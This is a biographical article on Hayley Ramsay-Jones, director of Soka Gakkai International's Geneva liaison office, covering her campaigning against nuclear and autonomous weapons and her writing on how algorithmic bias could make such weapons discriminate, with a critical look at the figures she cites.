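# Hayley Ramsay-Jones: career at Soka Gakkai International and in disarmament campaigns

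## Her post at Soka Gakkai International's Geneva office

Hayley Ramsay-Jones directs the Geneva liaison office of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the international association of the Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist organisation that began in Japan. She works on disarmament, speaking for SGI at United Nations meetings and campaigning against nuclear weapons and against autonomous weapons, which pick and attack their own targets. She also writes about how autonomous weapons could affect people who already face racism. Most of the public record of her work comes from SGI and a coalition it belongs to, so it covers what she did at particular meetings in much more detail than how she came to the job.

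### SGI and its standing at the UN

Daisaku Ikeda, the third president of the Soka Gakkai, founded SGI in January 1975 at a conference on Guam attended by representatives from 51 countries. SGI is based in Tokyo, and its members follow Nichiren Buddhism, a Japanese school. SGI's *Peace Activities Annual Report 2024* gives its membership as over 12 million worldwide. Scholars think that figure is too high, and recent estimates put believers in Japan at around 2.5 million. The difference matters somewhat for SGI's work at the UN, where it presents itself as a link between ordinary people and diplomats.

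SGI has held consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council since 1983. This accreditation lets a non-governmental organisation attend and address UN meetings but not vote. The Council grants it at three levels: general status for large organisations whose work spans most of the Council's agenda, special status for those active in a few of its fields, and a roster for others it may consult occasionally.

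### Why a Buddhist organisation works on weapons

SGI traces its nuclear work to 1957, when Josei Toda, the second president of the Soka Gakkai, spoke to 50,000 young people in Japan and called for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons. Toda died the following year. Ikeda later took up the subject in the peace proposals he wrote annually from 1983 to 2022. SGI still treats these proposals as guidance for its work at the UN.

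The second concern, autonomous weapons, came later. These weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. In a press release of 23 July 2026, SGI (2026) quoted a warning that Ikeda, its president, gave in 2014: robotic weapons, once ordered to attack, "automatically go on killing, without the intervention of human will", and feel no remorse. SGI chose the quotation partly to show that Ikeda had spoken early. He had, although the campaign against these weapons had already started in 2013. SGI joined that campaign in 2018.

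SGI groups the two kinds of weapon together because, in the words of its annual report, both rest on "the radical negation of others". That phrase covers several arguments, which would rule out different things.

One of SGI's arguments is that a machine violates people's dignity when it attacks them based on sensor readings and stored profiles, because it reduces them to data. SGI considers this wrong even if the machine never hits the wrong person, and warns that it risks making killing trivial. SGI also argues that human conscience has long acted as a restraint that supports international law, and that semi-automated attacks involving civilians would remove that restraint. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, Hayato Yamashita of SGI presented Ikeda's idea of an "ethical disconnect", which holds that war becomes more brutal when those who direct an attack are in a different place from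 those who suffer it. That is plausible, but it applies equally to long-range missiles and drones with human pilots, so it is not an objection to autonomy in particular.

SGI's remaining argument is that algorithms can reflect and amplify existing prejudice, so a weapon that relies on profiles might target people because of assumptions about their group. This is an empirical claim, and a defender of the technology could answer it with better data or by keeping such weapons away from human targets. It is the SGI argument that Ramsay-Jones has developed most in her own writing.

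In the July 2026 statement, SGI called for a complete ban on systems designed to select and engage human targets, a narrower demand than a ban on all autonomous systems. It also welcomed the attention negotiators were giving to "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross had also proposed a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons.

Ikeda also linked the two subjects in his 2020 proposal, which Soka Gakkai summarised in a newsletter on its peace activities. He warned that cyberattacks or artificial intelligence could destabilise nuclear weapon systems, and urged governments to start discussing a prohibition at that year's nuclear review conference.

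### The treaties and the coalitions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) come up constantly in this work. The NPT bars the transfer of nuclear weapons and obliges its parties to pursue disarmament. Its parties hold review conferences, with preparatory meetings in between, and civil society groups can speak at both. The TPNW, which states adopted at the UN in 2017, bans nuclear weapons outright for the countries that join.

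SGI supports both the TPNW and the older NPT. In May 2019 it was among 54 groups and individuals that signed an interfaith statement at an NPT preparatory meeting in New York. The signatories pointed out that both treaties forbid transferring nuclear weapons or helping other states to acquire them, and asked NPT parties to strengthen those shared rules whatever they thought of the TPNW. Even a government hostile to the TPNW could in principle accept this modest request.

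The third treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It has 128 states parties. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of officials from those states, does the detailed work. Decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. By the group's March 2026 session, according to SGI, 70 states had supported starting negotiations on a legally binding instrument. SGI hoped the review conference in November would lead to those negotiations.

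The conference did not do so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler noted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. As of late 2026, broad support in the forum closest to Ramsay-Jones's office has not produced a treaty.

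SGI works on these treaties through two coalitions. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) presses governments to join the TPNW. Stop Killer Robots, formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, brings together non-governmental organisations that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Both practise what campaigners call humanitarian disarmament, seeking to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people, whatever their military value.

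Senior SGI officials also support Stop Killer Robots. The coalition featured Hirotsugu Terasaki, SGI's director general for peace and global issues, as one of six supporters in a film about the movement. Ramsay-Jones is therefore one of several people who speak for SGI on autonomous weapons, and some of the others outrank her.

### What the Geneva office does

The SGI Office for UN Affairs represents SGI to the UN from New York and Geneva. Its staff follow official meetings, take SGI's recommendations to diplomats and sit on the committees that non-governmental organisations use to coordinate.

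SGI's work at the third meeting of states parties to the TPNW, in March 2025, was fairly typical. Soka Gakkai's *SGI Delegation Participates in Third Meeting of States Parties to TPNW* reports that Mohamed Ambrosini of the UN office read out SGI's statement, and that SGI submitted a working paper on disarmament education with an institute at Cornell University. Students from SGI's delegation spoke on panels. SGI also signed an interfaith statement that 107 organisations endorsed.

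None of this binds a government, and its effect is hard to measure. In 2024 SGI encouraged states to back a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly. The resolution received 166 votes in favour, but a coalition was lobbying for it, so nobody can say how many of those votes SGI influenced.

SGI's *Contact Us* page, as archived on 10 June 2026, lists three people in Geneva. It gives Ramsay-Jones's title as "Director, Geneva Liaison Office" and her field as disarmament. Elisa Gazzotti coordinates the programme on human rights education, and Alexandra Masako Goossens-Ishii coordinates the programme on environment and climate change. In a profile of Goossens-Ishii, the UN Decade on Restoration, a UN programme on repairing ecosystems, adds biodiversity to her responsibilities and describes her approach as based on human rights,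 public participation, and environmental and social justice.

Ramsay-Jones describes the office the same way in Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, an undated question-and-answer profile in which she looks back on 2020. She says its main work is human rights education, climate justice and disarmament, and that it takes a "race-sensitive, intersectional approach" to disarmament. This often means drawing attention to the disproportionate harm that weapons do to marginalised groups. It also means telling campaigners that their organisations, and her own, can perpetuate inequality.

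Intersectionality is the idea, rooted in Black feminism, that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism act in combination. Ramsay-Jones defines it similarly in *Intersectionality and Racism*, her 2021 chapter for the Stop Killer Robots coalition, where she adds discrimination by class and disability and cites writers including Angela Davis, Audre Lorde and Kimberlé Crenshaw. A study that compares women with men, and then black people with white people, can overlook a disadvantage that falls mainly on black women. Ramsay-Jones says that looking at one identity at a time is useful for seeing how particular kinds of discrimination differ, as long as the overlaps are also considered.

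The SGI page also lists three people on the New York side of the office: Hiro Sakurai, who directs the whole SGI Office for UN Affairs; Ivy Koek, who handles gender equality and women's empowerment; and Anna Ikeda, who handles disarmament. Since SGI presents the Geneva Liaison Office as part of the Office for UN Affairs, Ramsay-Jones presumably reports to Sakurai, although the page does not specify who reports to whom.

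Disarmament is the only field with a named person in each city. APLN, a network of security specialists in the Asia-Pacific region, describes Anna Ikeda's work as covering nuclear abolition and autonomy in weapons, which Ramsay-Jones also covers. Some of this overlap is probably because the CCW meets in Geneva and the First Committee in New York, and someone has to attend each. It is not clear how the two women divide the rest of the work.

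The stored copy of the staff page shows what was on SGI's website the day it was saved, but SGI may have last revised the text well before then. The page lists neither Ambrosini nor Miyuki Horiguchi, whom the Soka Gakkai described in March 2025 as SGI's program coordinator for disarmament. They may have left by June 2026, or the list may be incomplete.

### Which office she directs

The sources contain one real conflict over her title. A university report of June 2020 lists Ramsay-Jones as director of the SGI Office for UN Affairs, which would put her in charge of the New York office as well as the Geneva one. SGI's staff page and her own account both describe her as director of the Geneva office only.

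The Geneva title is much better supported because it comes from Ramsay-Jones and her employer, who are best placed to know. Soka Gakkai's *SGI at Summit of Future in New York*, an account of events in September 2024, and the 2026 staff page also both list Sakurai as director of the Office for UN Affairs. The title in the university report could easily come from carelessly shortening the one in her own profile, "Director of the Geneva Office at Soka Gakkai International Office for UN Affairs".

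The alternative is that she ran the whole office in mid-2020 and Sakurai took over later. No SGI source suggests this, but the sources dated around that time don't rule it out, because they omit her title. The Soka Gakkai newsletter covering events of 2019 describes her only as "of the SGI". SGI's *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, published in September 2020, has "Hayley Ramsay-Jones of SGI", and her 2021 chapter gives only the organisation's name under hers. SGI still left out the title in its 2024 annual report, when Sakurai certainly held the senior post, so the omission in 2019 and 2020 looks like house style and is weak evidence either way.

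No speaker biography, SGI staff page or event programme found so far gives her start date, her education or any earlier job. The earliest source for her Geneva title may be the undated profile, and the earliest with a firm date is the staff page of June 2026. She was working for SGI by March 2019, when she and Anna Ikeda convened a briefing in Geneva during a session of the CCW expert group.

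## Her part in nuclear and autonomous-weapons campaigns

Ramsay-Jones's first dated appearance for SGI at a UN meeting was in April 2018, almost a year before the March 2019 briefing, and concerned nuclear weapons. Most of her recorded campaign work since then has been on autonomous weapons, and much of it deals with racism within the disarmament movement.

### Nuclear weapons

On 25 April 2018, Ramsay-Jones read a joint statement for Faith Communities Concerned about Nuclear Weapons at a meeting in Geneva to prepare for the 2020 NPT review conference. She spoke during the session for non-governmental organisations. Twenty groups and individuals had endorsed the text, among them Christians, Quakers, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. It was the ninth such statement since 2014. The group had issued earlier ones at conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, at the 2017 NPT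 meeting in Vienna and when states adopted the TPNW.

The endorsers rejected any idea of security that puts one nation's concerns above the good of humanity and the planet. They urged all states to sign and ratify the TPNW, which had not yet entered into force. This was a stronger demand on governments than those in the interfaith statement of May 2019, which even opponents of the TPNW could have accepted.

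Ramsay-Jones was reading a collective text, so the speech shows that the group trusted her to represent it but is little evidence of her own views. SGI also submitted a separate statement, which her colleague Kazuo Ishiwatari presented to the meeting's chair, Adam Bugajski of Poland. These details come from *Faith communities issue interfaith statement calling for urgent action toward nuclear abolition*, an SGI press release that Religion News Service carried. Although this is SGI's own account, there is little reason to doubt it on who read a statement.

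She also spoke about nuclear weapons in Madrid, at the second World Forum on Urban Violence and Education for Coexistence and Peace, which ran from 5 to 8 November. She gave a joint presentation with Aurora Bilbao of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. According to Pressenza, a news agency that covered ICAN campaigners' activities there, the two discussed the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and how gender and race discrimination combine in nuclear disarmament. Ramsay-Jones probably gave the part on gender and race, because Pressenza interviewed her afterwards to learn more about it.

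The evidence for her involvement in June 2022 is weaker. SGI (2022) listed Ramsay-Jones as the contact on its press release about the first meeting of the parties to the TPNW, held in Vienna that month.

At the meeting, SGI co-sponsored a side event on helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land with Kazakhstan's foreign ministry, Kiribati's UN mission and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The speakers included survivors of nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and a young activist from the Marshall Islands, the site of 67 nuclear tests. SGI also ran a youth workshop with Senzatomica, an Italian anti-nuclear campaign, and co-wrote a working paper on disarmament education with an institute at Pace University in New York. SGI was one of 144 organisations that signed an interfaith statement, which Olivia Baro of the Pacific Conference of Churches introduced.

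The contact line shows only that SGI wanted journalists to send questions to Ramsay-Jones. SGI issued the release from Tokyo and named only Hirotsugu Terasaki and Sanya Rajpal as taking part in Vienna. Ramsay-Jones may have helped prepare the events, attended them, or done neither. SGI's choice of contact does not reliably show who did the work. For its July 2026 statement on autonomous weapons, one of her main subjects, it listed an official at its peace centre in Japan as the contact.

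### The Working Group on Intersectionality

SGI joined Stop Killer Robots in 2018. By March 2021, the coalition had 174 member organisations in 66 countries. A steering committee of founding organisations governed the coalition, and SGI did not have a seat on it.

In May 2020 the steering committee set up a Working Group on Intersectionality, which gave Ramsay-Jones a way to influence the coalition from inside. SGI says she and two others became its founding members because of their earlier work on inequality. The others were Thompson Chengeta of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Wanda Muñoz of SEHLAC, a human security network in Latin America and the Caribbean. Both of their organisations sat on the steering committee, but Ramsay-Jones's employer did not.

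The group was meant to make the coalition more diverse and inclusive, and to help it take an intersectional approach to its work on weapons. Success at one aim would not guarantee success at the other, since a coalition could recruit a more varied staff and go on making the same arguments to diplomats. The group could only make recommendations to the steering committee.

The working group held its first official meeting in August 2020. It already existed in June, when the coalition issued a statement supporting the Black Lives Matter protests, in which the coalition admitted that "we and civil society have failed to address systemic racism". The coalition does not say whether the group's members helped to write the statement.

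Neither SGI nor the coalition appears to have published the working group's recommendations, but the coalition changed in ways that fit the group's aims. Stop Killer Robots says that in 2020 it committed to a "race-sensitive and intersectional approach", almost the same phrase Ramsay-Jones uses for her office's work. It also launched a web page on how autonomous weapons could worsen discrimination. In November 2020 it developed a new vision statement, and its goals came to include challenging inequalities that technology reproduces. The working group may have prompted some of these changes, but the coalition does not credit it with any of them, and many organisations were making similar commitments that year.

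It is also unclear whether the group still exists. Its latest known mention is in the coalition's annual report for 2020, which covers events up to March 2021 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2022). In March 2021, the British organisation Article 36 took over coordination of the coalition from Human Rights Watch. The group could have ended in that reorganisation or carried on without publicity.

### A year-long forum on racism

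Ramsay-Jones's role is easier to trace in the Humanitarian Disarmament Forum, an annual gathering of campaigners who work on different weapons. SGI and Stop Killer Robots co-hosted the edition that began in 2020 and devoted it to race and intersectionality. They had agreed to host it before the pandemic, which forced it online and helped turn a short meeting into a year-long programme.

 The first part ran from 19 to 21 October 2020 and drew 115 people from 40 countries, a record for the forum.

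Ramsay-Jones opened the event with Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to the campaign, both called on disarmament campaigners to commit to a "race-inclusive, intersectional approach". Dominique Day, who chaired a UN expert group on people of African descent, gave the keynote and asked participants to examine how they might perpetuate racism themselves.

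The organisers wrote in the Humanitarian Disarmament Forum's *Race and Intersectionality* that they chose the subject because they thought the movement had made real progress on including women but had been slower to deal with racism. They also expected a fairer movement to win more solidarity from people who live with racism, and so to campaign better. That is plausible, but they offered no evidence for it.

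Much of the first part took place in "affinity groups", workshops that participants chose according to their racial identity. People of African descent might meet in one group and people of European descent in another, so that each could discuss racism more openly. The organisers acknowledged that choosing could be difficult, since people in different countries may see the same person's race differently. They asked participants to consider how much power their perceived skin colour gave them in most of the places where they worked and lived.

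Several months of self-study followed, with webinars and a monthly book club on subjects such as casteism and white privilege. The final part took place online on 3 November 2021. Ramsay-Jones co-hosted it and gave the opening remarks. SGI (2021) put attendance at about 65, a little over half the number at the start. A separate notice about the event called her director of SGI's UN office in Geneva (SGI, 2021), so she had the title by 2021, more than four years before the staff page of June 2026.

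She also did some of the organising. A student volunteer, writing for Pace University's International Disarmament Institute, described her as a forum organiser and a "prominent member" of the coalition, and recalled that Ramsay-Jones had contacted the student about helping. Few accounts of Ramsay-Jones's work come from outside SGI and the coalition. This one does, but it is not fully independent because the institute co-wrote the 2022 working paper with SGI.

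### Interfaith work and the London action

SGI has also campaigned against autonomous weapons alongside other religious groups. In February 2021 it coordinated the statement *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity* with the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi Northern California, a Catholic peace group. The signatories called for "an urgent and firm rejection" of the development of fully autonomous weapons. By the end of March, 33 faith communities and interfaith organisations had endorsed it. In May 2023 the coalition's interfaith group delivered another statement to the CCW expert group.

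Ramsay-Jones may have worked on either statement, since both fall within her field. But SGI's *Stopping Killer Robots*, which presents the two together, credits only organisations, and the coalition's account of the 2021 statement does not name her.

On 27 August 2024, the World Council of Churches hosted a discussion in Geneva with Christian, Muslim, Bahá'í and Buddhist speakers during a session of the CCW expert group. Ramsay-Jones joined by video for SGI. She warned that weapons that select targets using data and algorithms could discriminate against people, and connected this to the Buddhist idea that all life is interconnected: "you cannot build true happiness on someone else's suffering".

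Two months later she joined Stop Killer Robots campaigners in London for a street campaign called #VoteAgainstTheMachine. SGI dates the action to October 2024, during that year's First Committee session, and its photograph shows her in the front row. Campaigners in London and Tokyo wanted to show governments that regulation needed to catch up with technology. SGI's part in the campaign included surveys and conversations with the public, but SGI does not say whether Ramsay-Jones organised the event or carried out any of the surveys.

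Other staff represented SGI at some of that year's larger events. Hayato Yamashita and Sanya Rajpal, for example, took part for SGI in the Vienna conference on autonomous weapons in April. Therefore, not all of SGI's work on the subject can be credited to her, even in Europe.

SGI also says Ramsay-Jones hosted a series of discussions on "digital dehumanisation", the campaigners' term for technology that reduces people to data. It gives no date for the series, but mentions it beside a photograph of *Automated by Design*, an exhibition that Stop Killer Robots commissioned and SGI supported.

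### Where the campaign stands

SGI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) is the full text of its July statement calling for a ban on systems that target people. SGI's Global Perspectives Committee issued the statement without naming individual authors, so it is unknown whether Ramsay-Jones helped write it.

The committee also responded to governments that resist regulation because they think more precise weapons could reduce civilian deaths. It asked whether those governments would still accept such weapons if another state used them against their own people. This is a fair test of consistency, but it does not show that the claim about precision is wrong. A government could answer that if it were going to be attacked anyway, it would prefer the attacker to use the more accurate weapon. SGI's argument about dignity is a better answer because it does not depend on accuracy.

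Support for a treaty grew quickly before the CCW review conference in November 2026. SGI reported that 70 states backed negotiations in March, up from 42 the previous September. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The consensus rule made those numbers much less useful. Løvold, of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, described how the majority kept weakening its proposal to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". That reference was still in the draft at around 2:00 on the final morning but was gone by 3:30. Its removal matters particularly to SGI, which had asked for a prohibition.

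The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had not committed to binding rules and that the talks would run until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said in its press release that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The campaigners' description seems more accurate. The instrument could still become binding, but only if every government agrees.

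Besides Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats in a Politico report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Japan's position is awkward for SGI, which is based in Tokyo.

No source found so far shows that Ramsay-Jones attended the conference, and having an office in the same city is not evidence that she did. Løvold concludes that governments serious about regulating these weapons will have to work outside the CCW. Supporters of a nuclear ban took a similar route with the TPNW, which they adopted without the agreement of the nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined it.

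## Her writing and interviews on autonomous weapons

Ramsay-Jones spoke about race and disarmament before her earliest known writing on autonomous weapons. She gave her Madrid presentation on nuclear weapons as an ICAN campaigner in November 2018, according to SGI's *Nuclear Weapons and Racism* (2018). She probably applied an approach she had used on nuclear weapons to autonomous weapons, a newer subject, although she never describes it that way.

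Ramsay-Jones explains her concerns in the "Real Stories" profile published by Stop Killer Robots. Asked which automated systems worry her most, she answers "all of it". She thinks the root problem is people's tendency to dehumanise others, and she expects harmful uses of technology to keep appearing as long as people believe some groups are less worthy. If she is right, banning one kind of weapon would not remove the cause.

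She also worries that people cannot tell when an algorithm has discriminated against them, because they cannot see how it works. She mentions smaller slights too. As a dark-skinned person, she wonders whether an automatic soap dispenser or facial recognition system will detect her.

She is campaigning now because machines with the power to kill "haven't been normalised yet", so people can still decide whether to accept them. But she stresses that developers are already working on such weapons.

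### The UCLA meeting and the UN report

Ramsay-Jones set out her case in *Racism and Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a paper that the University of California, Los Angeles included in its June 2020 report on an expert meeting. She gave opening remarks at the meeting. According to *What's the harm in categorisation?* (Sim and Cheesman, 2020), it took place in October 2019 and brought together academics and activists who study data-driven technology.

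The meeting to which Ramsay-Jones contributed was meant to inform Tendayi Achiume, then the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. In her UN report, *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (2020), Achiume credits the UCLA institutes that hosted the meeting with valuable input, but she does not name Ramsay-Jones or SGI or discuss autonomous weapons. Both women use a London police database of suspected gang members as an example, but Achiume cites Amnesty International and other sources for it.

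### From biased software to a ban

The paper and her chapter in the coalition's campaigner's kit make much the same argument, starting with ordinary software and ending with weapons.

Bias can enter during a system's design. In the kit, published by Stop Killer Robots, Ramsay-Jones writes that white men develop most Western technology and that it works better for them. Bias can also come from data. She describes a student who searched Google in 2016 for "unprofessional hairstyles" and got mainly pictures of black women, while "professional hairstyles" brought up mostly white women. The search engine reflected patterns in what people had put online, so this could happen without anyone writing a rule about race.

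Achiume gives a clearer example of how this happens. A US health company used an algorithm to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its developers left race out and used past medical costs as a stand-in for need. The algorithm gave black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally sick. A weapon with no information about race could go wrong in the same way if it relied on something that varies with race, such as where a person lives.

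Ramsay-Jones's main evidence that these errors can build on themselves comes from policing. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but police send twice as many officers to one and record 40 offences there and 20 in the other. Software trained on those records will rate the more heavily policed district as twice as dangerous and send officers back to it. The new arrests will then seem to confirm the prediction.

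Her other policing examples are weaker. She reports that 78% of the almost 4,000 people in London's gang database were black, although, according to police figures, only 27% of those responsible for violent offences were black. Achiume gives the same percentages but says that the 27% refers to serious youth violence, which is a narrower category and a fairer comparison for a list of suspected gang members. Ramsay-Jones also cites a California state audit that found 42 infants under the age of one in a gang database, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being members. These cases show how bad police records can be, but because people compiled the records, the cases support her argument only if an automated system learns from or uses data like this.

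She also misstates a well-known result about software that predicts reoffending. She writes that it gave African-Americans a 45% higher risk score than white offenders of the same age, gender and criminal record. The 2016 study, by the news organisation ProPublica, instead found that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

The software's maker replied that any given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Researchers later proved that when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score generally cannot pass that test and also make each kind of error at the same rate for both groups. A weapons developer could therefore truthfully call a system unbiased by one measure even if it failed another.

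Ramsay-Jones also argues that a few prejudiced officers can make only so many discriminatory decisions, while software can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used, and in a weapon the mistake could kill. A defender of the technology could answer that soldiers are prejudiced too, so the weapon should be compared with the people it would replace. Her point about scale partly answers this objection, since soldiers differ from one another and some will refuse an order. But an error shared by every copy of a program is also easier to find and fix.

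She also expects autonomous weapons to weaken accountability. It is already hard in many countries to hold police or soldiers responsible for unlawfully killing people of colour. With an autonomous weapon, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commanding officer could each blame someone else, and even the system's creators might be unable to explain its choice. Achiume describes a similar problem in civilian life, where companies can use contracts and intellectual property law to keep their code secret, so victims struggle to prove discrimination in court.

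Ramsay-Jones concludes that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons. Other remedies are possible. For civilian technology, Achiume recommends that governments assess a system's effects on racial equality before adopting it and use only systems that outsiders can audit. She accepts that outright bans may sometimes be necessary, but only until the risk is low enough.

Applied to weapons, that reasoning would justify a ban that could one day end. Justifying a permanent ban requires either SGI's argument about dignity or a reason to think the bias will never go away. Achiume offers some support for thinking the bias will persist, arguing that discrimination is fundamentally a social and political problem that better modelling will not solve.

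### What the face-recognition figures show

In the UCLA paper, Ramsay-Jones contrasts an error rate of about 1% for white men's faces with 34.4% for dark-skinned women's faces.

The figures come from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software from three companies on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The software classified each face as male or female, but did not identify people or select targets.

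The 34.4% is also a difference between two error rates rather than an error rate itself. The worst of the three systems was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. This slip hardly matters, but a similar one in the kit chapter makes her case look weaker than it is. She gives an error rate of "over 19%" for darker-skinned people, which appears to be the gap between the same system's error rates of 22.4% for darker faces and 3.2% for lighter ones.

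The bigger difficulty is applying this study to weapons. That would require evidence that software for identifying people makes similar mistakes. The weapon would also have to rely on faces or something else that varies with race, and a missile that homes in on radar signals does not.

The mistakes would also have to make an attack on the wrong person more likely. Face-recognition software can wrongly match a stranger to someone on a list, or fail to recognise someone who is on it. In a weapon, a false match could kill a bystander, while a missed match would spare the intended target. The soap dispenser that fails to detect a dark-skinned hand is like the missed match. But failing to detect a person would be dangerous if the weapon had to recognise civilians to avoid them.

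A 2019 review of 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers, which Achiume quotes, is better evidence on false matches than the study Ramsay-Jones used. It found that many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a black or East Asian face than a white one.

Newer tests show that the problem persists in at least some systems. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of a face-search system that police used. At one setting, the system wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men, which is the kind of combined disadvantage that Ramsay-Jones writes about.

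According to the *Guardian*, police chiefs had raised the system's matching threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The reversal supports her argument more than the error rates do, because people may reject a fix that makes a system less useful to them, and an army under pressure could do the same.

Another of her figures is wrong as written. In the kit chapter, she writes that the London police's facial recognition system misidentified more than 98% of the people who attended a carnival celebrating Caribbean culture. *Face Off*, the 2018 report she cites by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, gives the percentage as a share of the system's matches. Police trials, including those at the carnival, had produced 102 false matches and two correct ones, so about 98% of the matches were wrong. The system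 scanned far more people without producing a match.

The corrected figure is still bad for the police, but it does not by itself show racial bias. To show that, one would need to know how often the system wrongly matched black people and white people at the same event. A crowd with many black people will produce many false matches of black people even if the software's error rate is the same for everyone.

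### The campaigner's kit

The coalition made the kit to give new and existing campaigners an overview of the issues and the steps they could take towards a ban. The chapter was previously dated to 2021, but its newest dated source is from January 2019, so Ramsay-Jones may have written it before the UCLA paper.

In the chapter, Ramsay-Jones connects the argument to the history of James Marion Sims, a 19th-century American doctor known as the father of gynaecology, who developed his methods through painful experiments on enslaved black women. Black women in the United States now die in childbirth at three times the rate of white women. She concludes that communities of colour often suffer the harms of new technology without getting its benefits, and she sees weapons that attack on the basis of data as a continuation of colonial violence.

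The example raises a useful question about who would bear the risks while armies learned how well autonomous weapons worked, though it does not prove anything about the weapons themselves.

In the chapter, Ramsay-Jones urges campaigners to deal with racism in their own organisations as well as in weapons. She asks them to look at whose voices are missing, confront people who misuse power and notice who takes up space. She argues that a movement without enough diversity among its members loses legitimacy, accountability and solidarity.

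This demand and the case for a treaty are logically independent, since a coalition's racial makeup doesn't determine whether it is right about autonomous weapons. They are linked in practice because campaigners who say that certain communities will suffer most are easier to believe when people from those communities help decide what the campaign asks for. It was also bold to put the demand in a coalition's own training material, since she was criticising the readers she needed to persuade.

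She made the same demand in an Instagram interview for the coalition on 15 September 2020. SGI reports that she said different forms of violence, including economic and political discrimination, are connected, and that weapons have long helped to preserve unequal power. She asked people to look for discrimination in themselves as well as in their organisations.

She also recorded a short video on feminist views of killer robots. SGI's *What's a Feminist Perspective on Killer Robots?* says the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy made it to launch a report. The centre's *Smashing the Patriarchy* (2020) has a chapter on racism and imperialism alongside others on masculinity and gender-based violence, so her usual subject would have fitted easily.

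### How others have used her work

Her writing is easiest to trace in the coalition's own material. In the kit chapter she writes that "racism operates at every level of the design process", then lists production, implementation, distribution and regulation. A Stop Killer Robots web page on race has the same phrase followed by the same list. She may have written the page, its writers may have borrowed from her, or both texts may have drawn on an earlier draft.

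She used a shorter version of the line in May 2022, when the coalition released *Immoral Code*, a film about machines that decide whom to kill. SGI (2022) says she advised the filmmakers on representation, race and gender. It also calls her a representative of the coalition's Working Group on Intersectionality, which suggests the group was still active more than a year after the coalition's 2021 reorganisation.

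Outside the coalition's publications, a 2022 article in the academic journal *International Review of the Red Cross* cites her work. The article covers the risks that autonomous weapons pose to people with disabilities. However, Wanda Muñoz, who co-wrote it, founded the working group with Ramsay-Jones.

Chengeta, the group's other founding member, has also written about racial oppression and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. *Autonomous weapon systems* (Chengeta, 2022) appears in a book from the policy institutes Chatham House and Brookings. Human Rights Watch, which used to coordinate the coalition, likewise argues that developers' biases could shape how a weapon chooses targets and that its operators might not understand it well enough to step in. These writers support her position, but they come from the same circle of campaigners, so their agreement is not an independent test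 of it.

No scholarly reply to Ramsay-Jones has turned up, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which is not part of the campaign, held a side event on bias in autonomous weapons during the CCW expert group's March 2025 session, with a speaker from the International Committee of the Red Cross (SIPRI, 2025). A SIPRI report on an expert workshop covers bias in military AI more widely.

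Both treat bias as a question of compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight and requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters. A system that does this less reliably for one ethnic group could therefore be unlawful to use in some places. A government that rejects both a ban and Ramsay-Jones's account of colonial violence would still have to answer this legal objection.
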